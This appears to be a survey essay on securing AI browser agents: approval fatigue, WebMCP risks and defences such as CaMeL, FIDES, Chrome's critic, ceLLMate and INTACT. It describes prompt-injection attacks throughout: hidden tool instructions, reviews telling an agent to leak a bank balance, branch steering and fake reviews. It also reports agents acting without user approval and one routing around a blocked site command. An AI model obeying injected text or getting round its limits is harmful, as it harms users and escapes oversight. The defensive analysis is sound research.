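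Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through between 9 and 23 per cent of warnings about malware and phishing. For warnings about insecure connections, the rate was 33 per cent in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. Design may explain part of this difference. Firefox required three clicks to continue and saved the decision, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning every time. Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw often. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

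Agents can ask for permission dozens of times during one task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test, reported by the website Hyrax, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) and an automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

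That decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they weren't tired. Anthropic was also arguing for its classifier, and most people find commands harder to judge than purchases or messages.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval on everyday tasks with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model had picked out, including all seven excessive ones. A third group first set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

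| Group | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when prompted | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Decided on actions a model picked out | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Set its own rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The third group chose "ask" for 81 per cent of its rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up. Yan's data do not show why people who set rules approved actions more readily.

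Fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the whole study took about 11 minutes. Some of the excessive actions probably looked helpful. In the group that decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made people more relaxed. But nobody had designed the requests to deceive them, as an attacker would.

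People find it hard to refuse a request for data that looks necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an imaginary assistant could share with various services. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need, and every question warned that this could happen. Participants shared unneeded data 78 per cent of the time when they believed it was necessary, and refused 62.5 per cent of the time when they recognised that it was not. They were more cautious with obviously sensitive data, and withheld Social Security numbers in about 46 per cent of cases where the task needed them.

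Wu and colleagues propose having a model answer many of these requests for the user, based on her earlier choices and those of similar people. This would reduce the number of prompts, but their model predicted people's decisions with 85 per cent accuracy, so about one answer in seven would be wrong. Even a correct prediction would only match what the user would have chosen, and people often share too much.

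### Which approvals are likely to work

User approval is most likely to work when requests are rare and the prompt gives the user enough information to judge the action. For a payment to a new account, for example, the user can check the amount and the recipient. A program should take those details from the payment form, since a deceived agent may describe the payment as part of the task.

Many prompts give the user much less to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. It found that prompts often showed a command without its effect on the files, and linked uninformative prompts to 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

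The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action. A browser could let an agent save a draft email without asking but require the user's approval before sending it, so she would be interrupted only for the step she can't undo.

Program code should also decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Shapira and colleagues warn that if the model decides, an attacker can present a harmful step as a helpful one that needs no confirmation. For example, an agent might ask before switching on the camera but follow a link to a hostile site because a comment says the current page is out of date. Users can't be expected to catch what the prompts miss. In a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants often did not notice when their oversight of an agent had lapsed.

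Users may pay more attention when they approve a plan at the start than when they approve each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety. A plan can't account for hostile text the agent hasn't read yet, so the user would still need to approve any serious departure from the plan.

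Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found little of this. Most agents either asked the user for permission constantly or let a model decide with little explanation. The researchers could not set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which freely opened Gmail. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve actions without telling the user, in one case the creation of an email draft.

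### What a website can tell about its visitor

An agent in a customer's browser can look just like the customer to a shop's server, because its requests come from the same browser with the same cookies. This is a problem for sites that have relied partly on people's restraint. InfoQ (2026) warns that an agent can expose gaps in a site's permissions that human judgement had masked. For example, a shop might leave its refund page open to all staff because they know that only managers approve large refunds. An agent working for a junior employee could approve one if it hasn't been told about this rule.

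Shapira and colleagues propose a protocol through which agents would identify themselves, much as browsers already state their name and version. A website could then require extra verification before an agent changed a delivery address, or moderate agents' forum posts more strictly. A criminal's bot could leave out this identification, but an agent that someone has fooled would normally still identify itself truthfully, because it is a legitimate company's software. Shapira and colleagues expect the protocol to help with only one of the nine kinds of attack in their study: unauthorised actions in the user's name.

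The label would also make it easier for a hostile site to send agents a misleading page that people never see. Vendors could reduce this risk by attaching the label only when an agent submits something, not when it opens a page. A hostile site then couldn't use the label to choose the first page it sends, but it could still use it to change the pages it sends after a submission.

### WebMCP and Chrome's warning

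With WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), a website can offer tools designed for agents. A shop might provide a tool that takes an order number and returns the delivery date, so the agent would not have to find the right page and read it. The site writes each tool in JavaScript and describes it in words for the model. A site can also tell from a tool call, but not from a click, that an agent is acting. An unofficial guide, WebMCP Expert, advises sites to record which requests come from agents and to set separate limits for them.

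*WebMCP* is a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, with editors at Microsoft and Google. It is not an official web standard. Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that the draft's security section was still empty when Chrome included an early preview in February 2026. In *Ready for Developer Testing*, a discussion thread from the same month, Hofmann (2026) called WebMCP an early prototype and said the group was discussing security at meetings every two weeks. By October 2026, Google was running a public trial for websites that signed up, and still described WebMCP as subject to change.

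On June 9, Google (2026) warned developers about two ways to attack AI agents through WebMCP. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. A legitimate site's tool can also return malicious text that someone else wrote, such as a user's comment. Google said it was impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself.

The trade press reported this under the headline *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026), but Google also said that the threat exists without WebMCP. A hostile comment can mislead an agent that reads it through a tool or on an ordinary page. The risk from a tool's description is more specific to WebMCP, because an agent has to rely on the description to learn what the tool does.

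Google advises developers to limit how much text an agent accepts from a tool, restrict the agent to sites relevant to its task, and ask for confirmation where needed. It also advises them to assume that a tool changes something unless its site indicates otherwise. Google's guidance for websites, updated in September 2026, describes labels for tools that return untrusted content, have serious consequences or only read data. These labels help when an honest site uses them to mark its visitors' comments as untrusted. But a hostile shop could label a purchasing tool as read-only, and an agent that trusted the label might skip the confirmation.

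Tools can also collect more personal data than they need. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* discusses a dress shop whose tool takes the customer's size. She never stated it, but her agent has it from earlier use and fills it in. A site could add more such fields to build a profile of her, and each would look like an ordinary part of the tool.

Scripts also threaten WebMCP. Chang, Yu and Yeh (2026) describe an attack in which a third-party script on the page tampers with the site's tools during a session. This attacker does need to run code, so a content security policy can stop the attack unless the site has already approved the script.

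## Limits enforced outside the model

A designer who expects someone to fool the model has to decide what the model can still do afterwards. David C recommends the simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle under $50 from shop.example. The agent has her login, saved address and saved card. To do the task, it must read reviews by people who are allowed to browse the shop and post there, but not to charge her card. Under the rule, the agent loses the use of the card as soon as it opens a review, so it can then choose a kettle but can't buy one.

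Splitting the work between two models avoids this problem. One model reads the reviews but has no tools, so a reviewer who fools it gains no new powers. The other can use the card but receives only a score for each kettle, because a written summary could carry a reviewer's instructions.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle more generally: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and it recommends building agents that do less. This recommendation conflicts with the design of browser agents, which are meant to be general-purpose.

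### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the work in this way and puts a program between the two models. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain its parts in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. For the kettle, it might work like this:

1. A planning model reads the customer's request and the list of available tools, but no web content. It writes a complete program: search for kettles under $50, get a review score for each, pick the highest and order it.
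2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the reviews, the interpreter gives them to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
4. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the values it is about to pass to it. A policy might require, for example, that the delivery address come from the customer's account.
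5. If the values pass, the tool runs.

Suppose one review contains an instruction to open the customer's mailbox. The instruction may influence the quarantined model's output, but the program has no line that opens a mailbox, so the agent doesn't open it. The plan alone determines which steps run, in what order and under what conditions, a property called control-flow integrity.

An attacker can still influence the values that go into those steps. The same review could get the quarantined model to report a score of 10 for a bad kettle, and the program would order that kettle unless a policy in step 4 blocked the order.

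### Microsoft's labels for data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also keeps a planner away from untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both FIDES and CaMeL to a two-model pattern that Willison described in 2023. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start, whereas FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. The FIDES planner's context contains only a variable name where an email's text would normally appear.

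FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If the customer and her husband may read a bank statement, and the customer and her accountant may read a tax letter, then only the customer may read a summary of both.

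Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it depends on no untrusted data. Another allows a message only if all its recipients are permitted to read everything in it. This second rule limits the damage even when an attacker has fooled the planner.

If applied strictly, these rules would block many ordinary requests, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if one of today's emails asks for it. FIDES can therefore let the planner learn a small, fixed amount from untrusted text. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and a policy can accept an answer that short. A choice among *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight kettles carries three. Three bits are too few to hold an instruction, but untrusted text can still lead the quarantined model to choose the wrong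 kettle.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES's planner but without its label checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks, none did. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers target, so this result depends on the data being labelled correctly.

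The table shows how much this protection reduced performance. The middle columns compare an ordinary planner with FIDES when both had to pass the label checks, and the last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary planner with checks | FIDES with checks | Steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
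| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES lost about 46 percentage points in both banking and Slack, the two settings where the steps most often depend on the data. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file, such as a bill, and following the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. A better model won't fix that, but it does help in travel, where GPT-4o often had trouble working with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

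Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL on a harder case, an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen. They used the OSWorld benchmark, which has tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Injected instructions could not add steps to the plan, but the agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading undefended models. The researchers also left out CaMeL's checks on values, because they found it hard to write a useful policy for a tool that clicks on a point on the screen. The tasks differ too much from AgentDojo's to rank the two systems, but both lost a lot of usefulness in exchange for security.

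### Why the open web is harder

A tool called "send email" always sends email, so a planner knows its effect before the task begins. A web agent, however, mostly clicks and types. Villa and Tan (2026) point out in *Prismata* that the same click command could complete a purchase, reply to a hostile review or open an advertisement, depending on the page. The agent has to look at the page to know what a click will do, and strangers may have written part of that page.

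The agent also often has to read a page to learn its next step. The shop may show a cookie banner, ask for a colour or list the kettle as out of stock. A program written in advance needs a branch for each possibility. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, compared with 41 tool calls and 40 branches for OSWorld. About half of each OSWorld plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

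Attackers can exploit those extra branches. Many plans include a step that closes any cookie banner, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, an attack they call branch steering. The quarantined model reported the banner's position, the program clicked on it as planned, and the agent landed on the attacker's site. The attack works without injecting an instruction or breaking any rule about control flow. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch its own list of permitted destinations and tools, so that a branch for closing banners could not leave the shop's site.

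*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) examined WebArena, a benchmark of everyday tasks on copies of websites, and found that a program fixed in advance could do all of them. For 81 per cent of the tasks, the program would not need a model while it ran. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to websites, which don't offer agents a complete list of named actions with known effects, rather than to the tasks.

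Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They wrote such a list for each site by hand, and their agent, Baya, wrote its program from the list without seeing the live site. Baya completed 77.8 per cent of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.1 per cent for an ordinary browser agent, and no attack from *WASP* succeeded against it. It took 327 seconds per task on average, about five times as long as the browser agent.

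This is good evidence that security doesn't have to make an agent less capable on a website that someone has mapped, but most websites haven't been mapped. Even a map wouldn't be enough for some requests, such as finding an email from the user's boss and doing whatever it says. Chow and colleagues accept that their method can't support these, because the steps themselves have to come from untrusted text.

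A compromise is to let the agent see the page with strangers' contributions hidden. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace each review or comment with a labelled box. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a box's contents, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten test websites, agents completed as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Someone has to mark which parts of each site strangers can write, which took 15 to 30 short rules per site. When a model did the marking, it missed 8.5 per cent of the groups of untrusted elements on GitLab and none on Reddit.

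### Chrome's permitted sites and its critic

Google lets Chrome's planner read pages but restricts where it can act. For each task, Parker explains, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can read, click and type on pages from read-writable origins. Anything it reads can therefore go only to a read-writable origin. The gating function doesn't read web content, so text on a page can't directly get an origin added to either set. A web address that the model composes could contain private data, so ordinary code limits such addresses to known public ones.

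A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the page, and approves or rejects the action according to whether it serves the user's goal. Parker says that CaMeL partly inspired the critic. In CaMeL, the isolated model plans the actions before any page can interfere, while in Chrome it reviews proposals from a planner that a page may already have manipulated. Chrome can therefore handle tasks whose steps can't be planned in advance, but it loses CaMeL's guarantee. The critic may also have too little information to judge an action, since whether a "Continue" button is safe to click depends on the page's text.

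Google's software in effect writes a new policy for every task, so neither the user nor the website has to write one. The policy blocks actions on unrelated sites and actions that plainly don't fit the request. Chrome also asks the user for permission before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

Google Cloud describes the critic as part of auto browse, so it is the only design discussed here that consumers can use. At launch, the origin limits tracked only the read-writable set, which may be why Gemini could still read another site's embedded page in the University of Washington tests. Parker doesn't report an attack success rate or how much time or money these layers add. He says Google expects to adjust them to reduce unnecessary friction, so they presumably block some legitimate actions.

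### Policies written by websites

*ceLLMate*, a system by Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), applies limits when the browser sends a request to a website. The researchers observe that a purchase always ends in a request to the shop's server, whichever buttons led to it. Restricting the agent's browser actions works badly. When the researchers blocked an agent's command for opening Hacker News, the agent searched for the site and clicked on the result.

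The website's developers, or a third party they trust, publish a list that translates the browser's requests into named actions, such as "view cart" and "place order". They also write a menu of policies for those actions. When the customer asks for something, a model that hasn't read any pages selects the smallest set of policies that would allow it. The customer confirms the selection, and the browser then refuses any request to the site that those policies don't allow.

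For her kettle, the selection might allow the agent to view products, change the cart and place one order of up to $50. Without the one-order limit, the agent could place two $49 orders, since each is under the $50 cap.

Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement by assuming that the agent was already completely compromised. They wrote scripts that directly attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12 while allowing the agent to read and comment on issues. It added 7 to 15 per cent to page-loading time, which is small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

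Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. The models chose the right policies for at least 94 per cent of tasks, but on shopping tasks with a condition such as a price limit, they got both the policy and its values right only 81 to 97 per cent of the time. ceLLMate also rejects a request to buy a coffee maker if the user doesn't name a shop, and users often make requests like that.

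The largest burden falls on websites, each of which would have to write its list and keep it up to date. If a list is missing an action, ceLLMate gives no more protection than browsers do today. ceLLMate is an open-source prototype for Chrome, and its developers hope that the lists will become a public standard. Shops may have some incentive to take part, since they don't want customers' agents placing fraudulent orders, but a small forum has less reason to do so.

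### Limits based on what a page element can do

In October 2026, Iqbal proposed INTACT, a defence that needs no help from websites. Browsers already distinguish between links, which can open a page, forms, which can send data, and headings, which can do neither. INTACT applies the same distinctions to the agent. It also records which company's script created each part of the page, because the browser treats everything in the main document as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, relying on the browser's origin alone missed 58.7 per cent of the elements that third parties had created or changed. Chrome's hiding of unrelated frames has the same gap, because an advertiser's text inside a shop's own document has the shop's origin.

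INTACT shows its planning model one page element at a time and applies the model's decision only to that element. If a note in an advertisement tells the agent to click "Delete account", the model reads the note only while deciding what to do with the note itself. The note can't be clicked, so the attack fails. INTACT also prompts the user before acting on any third-party element.

Iqbal wrote the policy himself. It has 90 general rules, derived mainly from web standards, and the user decides the remaining cases. To test it, he told the model to obey any instruction it found, then planted attacks on 1,091 real pages. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent got through, and these could only produce a request for the user's consent. Some users would approve such requests out of habit, but they would rarely see one in normal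 use, since 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks needed no consent.

Planning a task with INTACT took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5 and cost about twice as much, though still less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds. The same model wrote and judged both planners' plans, and by its judgments isolation reduced functionality on 3.7 per cent of tasks. That figure is probably too low for shopping, because a model that sees one element at a time can't compare two prices or find the best-reviewed kettle. The tests covered only planning on a site's front page and did not carry out the plans. INTACT is research code, and no browser includes it.

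### Sending a bank balance to a stranger

Suppose a review on the kettle's page tells the agent to find the customer's bank balance and post it as a reply, where the reviewer can read it. All these designs should prevent this if the customer's request doesn't involve her bank. For example, CaMeL's program has no step that opens the bank's site, and Chrome's permitted origins don't include it.

The test is harder if she asks the agent to check her balance first and buy the kettle only if she can afford it. The task then involves both sites, and the agent has to know the balance while it is working on the shop's site.

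CaMeL still blocks the reply because the plan doesn't include one. FIDES blocks it because the public may not read the balance. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that information can still leak to an outsider who watches what the agent does. If the agent buys the kettle, the shop could infer that the customer had enough money to pay for it. That reveals very little, but an attacker who could prompt many such decisions at different prices would learn more.

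Chrome's origin limits don't help in this version, because the agent is allowed to type on the shop's site. The critic would have to detect that posting a balance doesn't serve the request, or the customer would have to refuse when Chrome prompted her about sending a message. Either would probably work against an attack this crude. SOPGuard's warning about data moving between sites would also be useful.

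ceLLMate blocks the reply because buying a kettle doesn't require permission to post one. If the customer had also asked the agent to post a question about the kettle, however, the permission would be there, and ceLLMate doesn't check what a permitted message contains. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*. Fixed rules, they argue, can keep an agent away from an unapproved recipient but can't stop it from telling an approved one too much. They propose adding rules about which information suits which recipient and purpose.

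INTACT would keep the review from triggering a click on the reply button, but Iqbal did not consider attacks that span several pages, so INTACT's protection against this attack is unproven.

### Buying the wrong kettle

Now suppose the review doesn't mention the bank. A manufacturer has posted it, along with others, to make a poor $45 kettle look like the best one in the shop. The agent believes the reviews and buys the kettle.

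| Design | Why the purchase passes |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | The plan was to order the kettle with the highest score |
| FIDES | The policy allows a choice from a short list to depend on reviews |
| Chrome | The shop is a permitted site, and buying a kettle serves the request |
| ceLLMate | It is a single order under $50 |
| INTACT | The "Buy" button is the shop's own |

FIDES could stop it with a stricter policy that lets nothing untrusted affect the choice of product, but that would also stop the agent from using honest reviews to choose the best kettle.

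Any rule of this kind depends on a few facts, such as the site, the action, the amount and the source of the data. These may be the same for the good kettle and the bad one, in which case the rule must treat both purchases the same way. Telling them apart would require information about which reviews are honest, which no label records.

Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and exclude it from what Baya tries to prevent, giving the purchase of a counterfeit as their example. Villa and Tan consider fake reviews a problem for the platforms that host them, and point out that the problem existed before web agents. But a customer who leaves the choice to an agent loses the chance to notice that twenty reviews use the same phrase.

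Nikolić and colleagues limit the effect of a single review by having the quarantined model read each one in a fresh session, so an instruction in one review can't affect how the model scores the others. If a kettle has 20 reviews with an average score of 7, adding one hostile review that scores 10 raises the average only to 7.14. If the model read all the reviews together, the same review might cause it to score the kettle 10 overall. A manufacturer who can post 20 false reviews can still raise the average substantially without injecting any instructions.

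### Reducing the loss

Defenders of these designs can reply that a limit doesn't have to prevent every bad purchase if it keeps the loss small. ceLLMate's cap limits the customer's loss on a single order to $50. If she notices in time and the shop accepts returns, she may lose only the postage.

The two cases call for different treatment because the user can return a kettle but can't make a stranger forget her bank balance. It therefore makes sense to block the disclosure even when that is inconvenient, and to let the agent buy inexpensive things she can return. The browser can't always tell whether an action is reversible. Iqbal's rules treat any request sent to a server as impossible to recall, which is technically correct, but whether she can return the kettle depends on the shop.

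A narrower task helps more than a cap. If the customer names the exact kettle, a policy can require the order to match her request, so reviews can't change which kettle the agent buys. But she then has to choose the kettle herself, which was the part she wanted help with. The agent could instead suggest three and buy the one she picks. False reviews might still put a bad kettle on the list, but she could reject it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* uses a similar idea. When a plan needs a critical value that no approved source can supply, the system prompts the user for it before starting.

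Caps limit each customer's loss but not the manufacturer's total gain. If the same reviews lead 10,000 agents to pay $45 for a kettle worth $30, customers lose $150,000 in total, even though every purchase is within its cap. The shop or the agent's developer could spot a sudden rise in sales of one product, which a single customer's browser can't.

Some bad choices also do harm that has little to do with their price. An agent misled by fake reviews might book a clinic consultation for less than $50, but a refund would not undo the harm from bad medical advice.
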